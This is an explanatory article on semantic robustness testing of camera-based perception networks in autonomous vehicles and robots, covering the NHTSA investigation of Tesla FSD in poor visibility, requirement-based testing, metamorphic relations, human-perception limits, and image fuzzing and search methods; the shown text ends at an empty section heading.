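# Semantic robustness testing of neural perception in autonomous robots, and what it contributes to safety assurance

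## Why perception models need more than an accuracy score

Semantic robustness testing checks the neural networks that robots, drones and self-driving vehicles use to interpret camera images. The tester changes something in an image that a person can name, such as the weather, the time of day or the colour of a vehicle, and checks whether the network's output still meets its requirement. A neural network is a program made by adjusting a very large number of internal values until its outputs fit a set of examples. Since no programmer wrote out the rules, nobody can tell just by reading the program which features of an image determine the output, so much of the evidence about how the network behaves has to come from testing.

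Crashes in poor visibility make this a practical concern. On 17 October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that drives the car while a human supervises. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that occurred after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

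Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras to observe the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine incidents. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses to NHTSA revealed more crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine incidents.

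NHTSA describes these as concerns and has not found a defect. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can pursue a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA added six recent, potentially related incidents to it. An October 2026 timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) shows neither a recall nor a closure in the visibility case.

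Tesla could not answer two of NHTSA's latest questions with a single accuracy figure. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, dated 2 July 2026, the agency asks at what distance the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many of the examples used to train and test the degradation software show fog, glare or airborne dust.

### What a perception model receives and returns

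A perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data, here mostly camera images, into labels, positions, maps or control signals for a robot, depending on the task. Its input is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million numbers, each giving the strength of red, green or blue at one point.

The simplest task is classification, in which the model assigns one label to the whole image. For example, a rover that carries parcels across a university campus might have to decide whether the path ahead is clear or blocked. The model returns a score for each label, say 0.93 for "clear" and 0.07 for "blocked", and the rover's software either acts on the label with the higher score or compares one score with a threshold. If the developers make the rover stop at a lower score for "blocked", it will miss fewer obstacles but make more needless stops.

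A car needs more than one label because its software must identify and locate the objects around it. Object detection therefore returns a list of objects, usually as rectangles in the image, each with a class and a score. Further software turns the list into a *world model*, an estimate of the car's surroundings that the planning software uses to choose a path. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes errors of state in such a model, such as underestimating a road user's speed, from errors of existence, such as missing the road user altogether, and errors of classification, such as labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist. Missed objects, such as the lead vehicles that FSD never detected, are *false negatives*, and ghost objects, reported where there is nothing, are *false positives*.

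Segmentation labels every pixel in an image, so it gives the robot the outlines of objects as well as their presence. This suits a Mars rover, whose planner has to find a route between rocks. AI4Mars is a large collection of images from NASA's rovers in which each pixel has a terrain label. In *SEFAR*, a framework for semantic testing, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) used AI4Mars as a case study. They trained a model to identify big rocks and tested it against the requirement that it detect them wherever the terrain contains them.

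### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Developers usually set aside part of their labelled images, train the model on the rest, and measure how often it is right on the part they held out. Otherwise, a model could score well by memorising its training images. But the held-out images normally come from the same collection as the training images, with the same cameras, places and seasons, so the score measures how well the model performs on similar images.

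The arithmetic shows how little a rare condition counts. If an image set contains several conditions, the overall accuracy *A* is a weighted average:

*A* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

where *w* is the share of images showing a condition and *a* is the model's accuracy on those images. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 held-out images show fog, and that the model is right on 99% of the clear images but only 40% of the foggy ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.995 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.40, or about 98.7%. Had it been wrong on every foggy image, the score would still have been 98.5%. A robot working in a valley where one image in five shows fog would get about 87% from the same model.

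A condition missing from the collection has zero weight, so the model's accuracy in that condition does not affect the score. For example, Mozumder and colleagues generated images of Martian terrain in a dust storm, a condition absent from the available data, and found that the storm led the model to miss rocks. They point out that collecting real data for space missions, which could fill such gaps, is extremely expensive and impractical. Even on Earth, testers have to know which condition is missing before they can photograph it.

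An ordinary accuracy score also weights all errors equally, so missing a car ten metres ahead in the same lane lowers the score as much as missing one parked down a side street.

A model can also get the right answer by relying on a feature that merely tends to appear alongside it, and testing on more held-out images of the same kind will not reveal this. Researchers call this a *spurious correlation*. Suppose the developers of the campus rover staged and photographed all their blocked paths on one afternoon, when the sun was low, and photographed the clear paths around midday. Long shadows then predict "blocked" almost as well as the obstacles do. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on these examples, so it may learn to rely on the shadows instead of the obstacles. Its score on the held-out images is still excellent, because they come from the same two sessions and the shadows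 predict the label there too. On an overcast morning, when there are no long shadows, the model may classify a blocked path as clear and the rover may drive into a bench.

Mozumder and colleagues used road images to test a model against a requirement derived from Virginia's driving rules that the car must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. They began with images on which the model met the requirement and then altered the vehicle in front. Changing its colour to blue, green or teal consistently produced failures. Among changes of vehicle type, trucks appeared in the most failing images. Colour has no bearing on whether it is safe to accelerate towards a vehicle, so if the editing changed nothing else important, the model's output depended on an irrelevant feature. A pattern in the training images is a plausible cause, but the experiment alone does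 not establish it.

### Three ways of changing an image

In the broadest sense, a model is robust if its behaviour holds up when its input changes. Researchers have meant different things by "changes", and the differences are easiest to see in a single picture, such as one of a white car stopped in the lane ahead.

| Change | Example | How the tester specifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel change | Each colour value shifts by at most 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, in a pattern computed to mislead the model | A numerical limit on each value |
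| Image corruption | Blur spreads over the whole picture, as if the lens were out of focus | A formula and a degree of severity |
| Semantic variation | The white car becomes a blue car | A word for something in the scene |

A person would probably see no difference between the original and the first altered picture. Such changes matter if somebody attacks the model, and their exact limits make them convenient for mathematical proof, but they do not correspond to anything that happens on the road. Corruptions are closer to ordinary use, because lenses lose focus and sensors produce noise. The tester can apply the same corruption formula to any picture, but to turn a white car blue, the tester needs to know which pixels belong to the car and leave the windows, tail lights and road unchanged.

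The boundary between corruptions and semantic variations is slightly blurred, and fog can fall on either side. A uniform grey haze added to an image is a corruption. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a car 100 metres away may vanish while one 10 metres away stays clear. An image that reproduces this effect is a semantic variation because it shows a different scene.

Semantic variations are useful for safety because they can be described in the same terms as requirements. The driving requirement above has a precondition, which describes the scene (a vehicle within 10 metres, in front, in the same lane), and a postcondition, which states what the model's output must then satisfy (no acceleration). Someone who knows nothing about neural networks can therefore see that the precondition still holds if an edit turns the car blue, but not if it moves the car into the next lane.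 To make the same judgement about a shift of two steps in three million numbers, they would have to look at the picture and describe it in words. A model has *semantic robustness* when it keeps meeting its requirement while features irrelevant to that requirement vary. Mozumder and colleagues also express this idea as a logical formula.

### What safety assurance asks of a test

Safety assurance means establishing, before and during use, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers first identify *hazards*, which are situations that can lead to harm, such as a car accelerating towards a stationary vehicle that its software has not detected. They use these hazards to derive *requirements*, such as the rule about vehicles within 10 metres. They then gather *evidence* that the system meets the requirements from tests, analysis and experience in use. They present this evidence in a *safety case*,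 a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

Engineers need to state the robot's environment as carefully as the requirement it must meet. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which they intend a system to operate, such as certain roads in daylight without dense fog. It determines which semantic variations a tester must take seriously. A failure in dust counts against the safety case if the domain includes dust. If the domain excludes it, somebody has to show that the robot, or the person supervising it, will recognise dust and respond in time. NHTSA's investigation concerns this recognition and response, because the alleged defect is in detecting poor visibility and warning the driver. Tesla's public statements have described a very broad domain. NHTSA asked the company to confirm or correct several examples, including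 a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

Evidence about perception is hard to obtain in any domain. Hoss and colleagues concluded from their review that testing perception for safety remained an open issue. They divide the problem into choosing criteria and metrics, choosing scenarios, and obtaining reference data on what was really there. Testing is difficult partly because nobody can fully specify what a perception system should do with every possible image, so the tests are always incomplete. Incomplete tests can still be very informative, but what we can learn from them depends on why the tester chose them.

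One purpose of testing is to find faults. The tester picks conditions in which the model is likely to fail and follows up on promising results. Even a single genuine failure is useful, because it gives the developers something to repair. The SEFAR framework takes this approach, starting from images on which the model meets its requirement. It varies broad features, such as the vehicle in front, and where these produce failures it moves on to finer features, such as particular colours. It can give low priority to features that rarely cause failures, which makes efficient use of limited testing effort.

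The other purpose is to estimate reliability. Hoss and colleagues use *reliability* for the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. To estimate it, the tester chooses inputs that represent actual use, following the *operational profile*, which is the probability of each kind of input occurring. Most of these tests will be routine, and a good model will pass nearly all of them, which is evidence of its reliability.

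A failure rate means different things when tests are meant to find faults and when they are meant to estimate the probability of failure on the road. Suppose a search for faults produces 200 images with a blue car ahead and the model fails on 40, a failure rate of 20%. The probability of failure on the road also depends on how common blue cars are and how often the model fails in other encounters. If blue cars make up 2% of the relevant encounters, the 200 images fairly represent them, and the model fails on 0.1% of all other encounters, the probability of failure per encounter is 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.5% rather than 20%. Each of these three assumptions needs its own evidence. The second is especially doubtful when the search deliberately targeted conditions in which the model fails. A search that finds no failures is equally hard to convert into a probability, since it may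 have missed those conditions.

The Tesla case has the same gap. Nine crashes are ample reason to investigate how a camera-based system behaves in glare and dust, but calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how far the cars had driven with FSD engaged in such conditions. Total mileage is weak evidence about conditions that make up a tiny part of it, though in one post quoted by NHTSA, Tesla cites its fleet's enormous mileage to claim that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but those figures would not separate fog from clear air. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA of limitations in its data and labelling, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

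## Stating which variations must not matter

Before making any images to test whether a perception model fails on blue cars, a tester has to decide what the model must do and which features of the scene may change without changing that requirement. Both are hard to state when the input is a grid of numbers. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that it is unclear how to specify that an image contains a car.

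One way around this is to write the requirement in words and let software learn from labelled images what the things it describes look like. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a fixed template: if the precondition holds, the model shall satisfy the postcondition.

### From a traffic law to a test

Their best example is the driving requirement from the previous section, that the car shall not accelerate "if a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane". They build the precondition from a glossary of terms, each either true or false of an image. The distance condition holds if any one of three terms is true (up to 4 metres, 4 to 7, or 7 to 10). The images come from a driving simulator. Software describes each image as a graph of objects and relations, such as a car being in a particular lane, and uses the graph to work out which terms hold.

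The postcondition supplies the test oracle, the rule for deciding whether an output is correct. The model returns a steering angle and an acceleration for each image, and the oracle checks only that the acceleration is zero or less.

This requirement is much weaker than the law. Section 46.2-816 of the Virginia Code forbids following another vehicle too closely, which Mozumder and colleagues interpret using the rule that a driver should stay two, three or four seconds behind. At 90 km/h, a car covers 50 metres in two seconds, so a car 30 metres behind another is too close, but the requirement does not apply at that distance. A car 8 metres behind passes the test if it holds its speed, although it ought to be dropping back. Mozumder and colleagues deliberately made the precondition stricter than the law and the postcondition looser, so that any violation of the requirement would also violate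 the law. The requirement is therefore a *necessary condition* for lawful driving, and a model that meets it may still be driving unlawfully.

Even this holds only if the car is moving fast enough. At 18 km/h a two-second gap is exactly 10 metres, so a slower car can be within 10 metres of the next one and still leave a two-second gap. For example, when a queue moves off from a traffic light, a driver a few metres behind the next car can lawfully accelerate. A single image does not show speed, so the oracle would count this as a violation. To exclude such cases, the tester would have to record the car's speed with each image and add a minimum speed to the precondition.

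Requirements that demand an action are even riskier. Another RBT4DNN requirement is that the car shall accelerate if its lane has a green light and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. A car already travelling at the speed limit could pass this test only by speeding, and because the precondition omits pedestrians, the requirement applies even when one is in front of the car.

### Three definitions of robustness

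Let *N* be the model, *x* an image and *X* the set of all possible images. Let *f* be a feature, such as the colour of the vehicle in front, and Δ(*x*, *f*) the image with that feature changed. *P*(*x*) means that the image meets the precondition, and *Q*(*N*(*x*)) means that the model's output meets the postcondition.

The simplest definition, which Mozumder and colleagues take over from RBT4DNN in their later framework, SEFAR, is that the output stays the same under every feature change in a set *F*:

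∀*x* ∈ *X*, ∀*f* ∈ *F*: *N*(*x*) = *N*(Δ(*x*, *f*))

The second definition concerns the requirement and involves no change at all. Whenever an image meets the precondition, the output must meet the postcondition:

∀*x* ∈ *X*: *P*(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*N*(*x*))

A statement with an arrow is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. An image of an empty road makes the left side false, so it satisfies the following-distance requirement whatever the model does.

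SEFAR combines the two. If the model meets the requirement on the original image, it must still meet it after the change:

∀*x* ∈ *X*, ∀*f* ∈ *F*ₚ: [*P*(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*N*(*x*))] ⇒ [*P*(Δ(*x*, *f*)) ⇒ *Q*(*N*(Δ(*x*, *f*)))]

Here *F*ₚ contains only features that are irrelevant to the precondition. Colour belongs in it, but distance does not.

Suppose the tester changes the colour of a car 8 metres ahead from white to blue. The table lists four possible pairs of outputs and the result for each under the definitions.

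| Acceleration, white car | Acceleration, blue car | Output unchanged? | Requirement met on both images? | Requirement still met after the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −0.30 | −0.10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −0.30 | +0.20 | No | No | No |
| +0.20 | +0.20 | Yes | No | Yes |

In the second row, the model brakes slightly less for the blue car. This is a failure under the first definition, although neither output breaks the requirement. The fourth row is more worrying because the model accelerates towards both cars but still satisfies the combined definition, since it had already failed on the original image. By that definition, a model that failed on every image would be perfectly robust. SEFAR therefore starts from images on which the model meets the requirement, and a tester should also report how often the model failed on the originals.

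The combined definition is weaker than the second one, since a model that met the requirement on every possible image would still meet it after any change. Its advantage is that it helps with diagnosis, because if the two images really differ only in the colour of a car, the tester knows that the change of colour caused the failure.

### Feature trees

To use the combined definition, somebody has to list the features in *F*ₚ. SEFAR organises them into trees, with broad features at the top and narrower ones below. Three of its rules for the driving images read:

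```
VehicleInFront = or(Type, Color, _)
Type = xor(Truck, Bus, Sedan, _)
Color = or(Black, Green, Blue, _)
```

Each rule has the parent on the left and its children on the right. The children of an `xor` rule are mutually exclusive, since a vehicle cannot be both a truck and a bus. The children of an `or` rule can occur in any combination, so a car may be partly black and partly green. The tester selects a feature by its path from the top of the tree, such as `VehicleInFront:Type:Truck`, and can combine two paths to specify a green truck. Full paths are necessary because trees can share branches. The vehicle in the lane to the left also has a type and a colour, so "truck" alone would leave it unclear which vehicle to change.

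The underscore is an open slot for children that the tester has not listed, such as teal. SEFAR found teal by asking a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, to describe how failing images differed from their originals.

For the following-distance requirement, Mozumder and colleagues allow changes to the background and to the type and colour of the vehicle in front. They use another requirement, that a car must not pass a stopped school bus, to show how a badly chosen feature invalidates a test. If the tester allows the vehicle's type to vary, the bus may become a sedan. The precondition is then false and the car is allowed to pass, but an oracle that checks only the output will still report passing as a failure.

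The formal definition guards against this, because an edited image that no longer meets the precondition cannot count as a violation. The procedure that generates the tests, however, checks only the postcondition and relies on the tester to choose suitable features, so Mozumder and colleagues had to measure separately how often the edited images still met the precondition.

Even the following-distance features are not entirely safe to vary. An edit to the background might remove the lane markings, making it hard to tell whether the two vehicles are in the same lane. The open slots add to the problem because nobody can check in advance that an unlisted feature is irrelevant. SEFAR discovered one such feature, a traffic light pole, in tests of a requirement that applies only when the car is *not* in an intersection. Such poles usually stand at intersections, so somebody should recheck those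 images before calling them failures.

### Relations between outputs

So far the tester has needed to know the correct output. In *metamorphic testing*, the tester instead specifies how the outputs before and after a change should relate. If the campus rover's model labels a path "clear" at noon and "blocked" at dusk, and only the light has changed, at least one answer is wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing the true label, but can't tell which answer is wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass the test.

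In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues distinguish *invariant* outputs, which should not change, from *equivariant* ones, which should change along with the image. If the tester shifts an object 20 pixels to the right, an object detector should move its rectangle by the same amount but keep the rectangle's size and the object's class. It should also neither lose an object nor report a new one.

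Traffic rules supply relations of another kind, in which the change should alter how the car drives. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn 38 German and 72 Californian rules into relations with a fixed form. Given that the car approaches an intersection, when the tester adds a red light, then the car should slow down. It should also slow down when a dust storm or snow replaces clear weather. A model whose output stayed the same in the dust would satisfy the "output unchanged" definition but fail this test.

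Three testing experts judged that more than 93% of the relations for each region agreed with the rule behind them. One exception required the car to slow down when the tester added a 50 km/h sign, but a car already doing 40 km/h does not need to. Another required the car to keep its current speed at a green light, which would keep a stationary car from moving off. Such relations are valid only for certain starting speeds, so AutoMT tries to select original scenes in which they apply.

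Liang and colleagues also asked 15 licensed drivers whether the predicted driving was reasonable in 118 pairs of scenes. The drivers' judgments matched the relations' results in 66.2% of cases. In 14.8%, a model violated the relation but the drivers saw nothing wrong, for example when it kept its speed in snow they considered harmless. In the other 19%, the model satisfied the relation but the drivers objected. When a red light was added to one scene, for example, the model slowed down, as the relation required, but the drivers expected it to stop.

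The drivers therefore accepted about a third of the behaviour that the relations marked as violations (14.8 of 44.1 percentage points). They are not a perfect standard either, since their agreement with one another was only fair. But on these figures, people should examine each case before treating a broken relation as a safety violation.

### Limits set by human perception

The relations in AutoMT do not specify how much snow should slow the car down. For changes that degrade the whole image, Marsha Chechik's group at the University of Toronto proposes that the model must cope with any that do not impair human perception. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this into requirements that a computer can check.

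They first need a scale for how much an image has changed. Theirs runs from 0 to 1:

Δᵥ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image; otherwise Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when nothing visible has been lost. The scale matters because the same setting affects pictures differently. For example, brightening may reveal a car in a dark photograph but wash one out in a bright photograph.

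To find people's limits, they showed images to about 2,000 participants for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether there was a car. They used eight alterations, including frost, blur and noise, and took as the limit for each the point at which people did significantly worse. From these limits they derived two kinds of requirement:

- *Correctness-preservation*: within the range that people tolerate, the model must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. Checking this requires true labels.
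- *Prediction-preservation*: within that range, the model must keep its original answers at least as often as it does under the slightest alterations. This needs no labels.

The limits for frost were 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for predictions. The limits for image contrast were 0.77 for correctness and 0.28 for predictions, so people began to change their answers well before their overall accuracy fell.

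None of 13 image classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence. The correctness requirement allows no loss of accuracy, so even a small loss fails it. The six models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, lost at most about half a percentage point. The seven models for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, did worse, and one lost eight points when the contrast changed.

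The limits apply to recognising cars at a glance, whereas a driver usually has longer to look, so they are narrower evidence than the slogan "if a human can see it" suggests. They also depend on the images. For frost in CIFAR-10 pictures, the correctness limit was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Since each limit is the point where a decline becomes statistically significant, a larger experiment could detect smaller declines and set stricter limits. According to the programme of the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2023), a later system from the group, DecompoVision, extends the approach to object detection and segmentation by splitting these tasks into simpler ones, such as locating an object and then classifying it.

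Human experiments can therefore replace a guess about how much frost a model should tolerate, but they have not shown which objects in a scene may change. In their earlier paper, Hu and colleagues considered only changes they could define as mathematical transformations. They left open how to handle others, such as a change in a pedestrian's clothes, and turning one white car blue raises the same unsolved problem.

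### Who decides what is irrelevant

In the end a person decides, and in my reading of this literature's formalism nothing in the definitions checks the decision.

For SEFAR, Mozumder and colleagues picked features they felt were "non-controversial", and they describe the trees as a limited sample chosen for convenience. They suggest using lists written by domain experts as a next step.

Unlisted features are a harder problem than wrongly listed ones, because they produce no suspicious images. The open slots help only a little, because SEFAR looks for new features only under a parent that somebody has already named, and only among differences that its edits produced. It may find teal under `Color`, but no branch of the driving trees leads to a raindrop on the camera lens. The tree for Martian weather, which lists dust storms, strong winds and sun glare, has no open slot.

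A checklist is a more systematic source of variations. Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of what can go wrong at each stage of computer vision, from the light source to the camera. They found 954 of its 1,470 entries relevant to changes in a single image, including the lens going out of focus, but their experiment covered only eight alterations. The National Academies note that robots in open environments will meet new kinds of object even within their operational design domain, so no catalogue can be complete. Novelty-detection software can also miss these objects, particularly if they differ from familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training images.

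A variation can leave the correct label unchanged and still change what the robot should do. One of SEFAR's "non-controversial" choices is that the presence of a big rock does not depend on the weather. This is true, but a thick enough dust storm will hide the rock from the camera. The rover should then slow down or stop, and a requirement to label the rock does not allow for that. A car that brakes in dust still meets the following-distance requirement not to accelerate, but it fails the green-light requirement.

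The remedy is to write a separate requirement for poor visibility. For example, the tester could require that the model's score for "clear path" not rise as fog thickens, or that the robot stop once it can no longer see as far as its stopping distance. The National Academies similarly recommend that a car slow down and move closer when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, since it may then recognise the object. They also say that a system should ideally detect when it has left its operational design domain and refuse to operate. But a detector that relies on machine learning will also make mistakes, so it needs its own requirement and tests. Somebody must also decide how thick the dust can get before the rover has to stop instead of finding the rock.

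## Making test images by transformation, recombination and simulation

Once testers have decided which features may vary and by how much, they need images with those variations. Photographing the same street in sunshine, fog and snow is slow, and people then have to label every picture. Testers therefore prefer methods that supply the expected answer along with the image. They can alter a labelled photograph with a formula, paste in an object from another labelled photograph, or build the whole scene in a simulator.

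### Changing the picture with a formula

The easiest method applies a formula with a few adjustable numbers, such as an angle of rotation or an amount of blur, to a labelled seed image. For example, software can brighten a picture by adding the same amount to every colour value and capping the results at 255. The scene stays the same, so the tester can usually keep the original label. Geometric changes need more care because they move the objects in the image, and mirroring turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign.

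Realistic haze requires extra information because its effect depends on distance. The usual formula for each pixel is

*I* = *J* · *t* + *A* · (1 − *t*), with *t* = e^(−*βd*)

where *J* is the pixel's value in clear air, *A* is the colour of the haze, *d* is the distance in metres and *β* is the density of the haze. If *β* is 0.03, an object 10 metres away keeps 74% of its original contribution to the picture, but one 100 metres away keeps only 5%. A single photograph does not record *d*.

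Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, got round this by using stereo images, which are pairs taken by two cameras side by side. Software can estimate distance from these pairs, and the researchers used the stereo data to simulate haze and poor focus. They tested several person detectors on these effects and on simpler changes that ignore distance. Some barely perceptible changes caused catastrophic drops in performance.

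Pezzementi and colleagues also measure how many false alarms a robot would have to produce to keep detecting a person. If haze lowers a person's detection score from 0.9 to 0.2, the developers have to lower the detection threshold to 0.2, and the robot will then react to many things that are not people. For a detector called MS-CNN, they show examples in which moderate blur or haze raised the necessary rate of false positives by three to five orders of magnitude. If the detector had previously produced one false alarm per 1,000 images, it would now produce between one and 100 per image. They chose the examples with the largest changes, so we cannot infer from these figures how often such large increases occur.

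They also found that a detector's results on the simpler changes could sometimes predict its performance on the stereo-based ones. This is useful because many image collections contain no distance data. The team continued the work in *Perception robustness testing at different levels of generality* (2021).

Other researchers looked for a better way to choose the tests. One idea, *neuron coverage*, counts how many of a neural network's internal units the tests activate. It was adapted from software testing, where testers count how many lines of code their tests execute. Pavlitskaya (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, found no evidence that the coverage measures studied helped improve robustness.

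Researchers have also made the scoring stricter. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, trained two networks to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Their *robustness score* is the share of images that a network classifies correctly at every setting in a stated range. For rotation by up to 15 degrees, an image counts as a failure if the network misclassifies it at even one angle. Nobody can test every angle, so the measured score is an upper limit on the true one.

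Both networks scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness. Their training images included random rotations and colour changes, which probably explains part of this. They did much worse when brightness varied across the picture, as it does when part of a sign reflects the sun. Their robustness to stickers on signs was very low.

Testing one change at a time also misses failures. In one example from Berghoff and colleagues, the robustness score was 94.7% for moving the sign within the picture, 93.0% for resizing it, and 85.5% for doing both. At most 12.3% of images (5.3% plus 7.0%) failed at least one of the separate tests, but 14.5% failed the combined test. If the combined test used the same ranges of position and size, at least 2.2% of images failed only when the sign was both moved and resized.

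### Pasting real objects into real scenes

Adding a new car to a street scene takes more than applying a formula to the whole picture. In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) adapted *fuzzing*, a long-established way of testing software that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. They cut cars and people out of some street photographs and pasted them into others. The photographs came from Cityscapes, a collection in which people have labelled every pixel. Labelling an image takes over 90 minutes, so reusing the labels saves a great deal of effort.

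To add a car, their software works as follows:

1. It chooses a base photograph that contains a road.
2. It picks a random car from another photograph. No other object may hide part of the car, and the longer side of its outline must measure at least 100 pixels.
3. It checks that the vanishing points, where the parallel edges of the road seem to meet, lie in the same quarter of both pictures. It also checks that the car's lower left corner would land on the road and that the car's brightness is within about 2% of that of the area it will cover. If any check fails, it tries another car.
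4. It pastes the car at the same pixel coordinates as in its own photograph, so that its size suits its apparent distance.
5. It changes the labels of the covered pixels to "car".

The same outline determines both the new pixels and the new labels, so the expected answer stays correct without human work. Adding a person works the same way. To recolour a car, the software shifts the hue of its pixels and leaves the labels unchanged. Dark windows hardly change, but red brake lights may turn blue along with the paint.

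The checks do not catch every error. Pasted cars have no shadows, and one was placed on top of a person walking a dog. Removing a car is harder than adding one, because software has to generate the background behind it, and nobody knows the correct labels for a generated background. Moving a car creates the same problem, and the rendering methods available at the time could shift objects by only a few metres.

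Woodlief and colleagues made 150,000 test images, split equally among added cars, added people and recoloured cars. They began with 3,475 photographs and discarded 42 on which the best model already did poorly. They then ran five leading segmentation models on every test image and compared the percentage of correctly labelled pixels before and after the change. They counted a drop of at least one percentage point as an inconsistency.

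The 750,000 runs produced 1,210 inconsistencies, or about one in 620. In 20 of these, the score fell by more than ten points. In one case, the added car hid part of a truck, and the model EfficientPS labelled some of the remaining truck as a building. Benchmark rank was a poor guide to robustness in these tests. EfficientPS had the second-highest benchmark score of the five models but the most inconsistencies, 477, and the highest-scoring model had the next most, 211.

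Adding cars caused 877 of the inconsistencies, adding people 280 and recolouring only 53. By contrast, Mozumder and colleagues' driving model repeatedly failed when the car in front changed colour. Colour may well matter for producing driving commands, as their model did, but not for labelling pixels, the task tested here. The two teams also edited the images differently, which could also explain the different results.

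The one-point cut-off excludes some failures that would matter on the road. A distant pedestrian may occupy half a percent of the picture, so a model could miss the pedestrian entirely and lose only half a point. The three researchers also judged many of the failing images they inspected to be unrealistic, including about half of those behind the larger drops for EfficientPS. They argue that this is tolerable because a person can reject a bad image in a few seconds. The software took about 0.6 seconds to add a car or a person, and it was still finding new inconsistencies after 150,000 tests.

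### Searching for the most damaging settings

The fuzzing software chose its edits at random, whereas a search uses the result of each test to choose the next one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird’s Eye View Detection* (2025), applied this to models that combine images from several cameras around a car and place the detected objects on a map seen from above. They varied colour, motion blur, and the scale and position of the image. Each camera has its own settings, so with three colour settings and six cameras, the search adjusts 18 numbers. "Black-box" means the search uses only the model's outputs.

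An obvious approach would be to look for the settings that give the lowest detection score. The trouble is that this score changes in jumps, because a predicted object either lies close enough to a real one to count or it doesn't. A small step in the right direction may therefore leave the score unchanged and give the search nothing to follow. Wang and colleagues maximise a distance instead:

*L* = Σᵥ min(*d*ᵥ, *τ*)

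Here *d*ᵥ is the distance between real object *v* and the nearest available prediction of the same class, and *τ* is the distance beyond which a prediction no longer counts. As the predictions move farther from the real objects, *L* rises smoothly until each *d*ᵥ reaches *τ*.

Their search algorithm, SimpleDIRECT, first tests the middle of the allowed range of settings. It then divides the range into thirds, tests the new centres and keeps subdividing the most promising regions. A region ranks highly if its centre gives a large *L*, or if *L* changes steeply nearby and the region is large enough to contain a worse setting.

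They compared the methods on five frames, each a set of camera images, with a model that originally detected an average of 38.4 objects per frame. The table gives the number of objects the model still detected under the most damaging settings each method found. Each of the three searches could test up to 2,000 settings. Bayesian optimisation, an established alternative, chooses each new setting by fitting a statistical model to the results so far.

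| Method | Colour | Scale and position | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum strength in each direction, no search | 28.8 and 23.4 | 19.2 and 21.4 | 36.0 and 36.2 |
| Worst of the random settings | 24.4 | 19.6 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 19.8 | 15.6 | 23.2 |
| SimpleDIRECT | 23.2 | 14.4 | 21.4 |

The blur results show that turning a setting up to its maximum can miss most of the damage, because the direction of the blur matters too. SimpleDIRECT beats random settings in every column, though only slightly for colour. Bayesian optimisation found a much worse colour change, which proves that SimpleDIRECT had not found the worst one, but it took 55 minutes, against fewer than ten for SimpleDIRECT.

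The gap is wider when random testing tries fewer changes. On a larger set of 6,019 frames, Wang and colleagues tested a small version of the BEVFormer model, whose average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) was 0.132 on unaltered images. The worst of five random colour changes per frame lowered it only to 0.122. Running the search on just 300 frames and reusing each result on the next 19 frames lowered it to 0.007.

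The two kinds of test can also produce different results for the same model. BEVDet had performed fairly well on randomly generated corruptions in earlier research, but SimpleDIRECT reduced its precision from 0.300 to zero with each of the three changes. PolarFormer was the most robust model overall. The precision of its most accurate version fell from 0.429 to 0.329 under colour changes, but to 0.119 when the images were rescaled and shifted.

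Wang and colleagues justify their changes by noting that cameras differ and that moving cars produce blur. This makes each type of change plausible, but not every combination the search may select. For example, the search could tint the left camera's image green while darkening the right one's, and somebody would have to show that this can happen to a real car.

### A search on a laptop-repair robot

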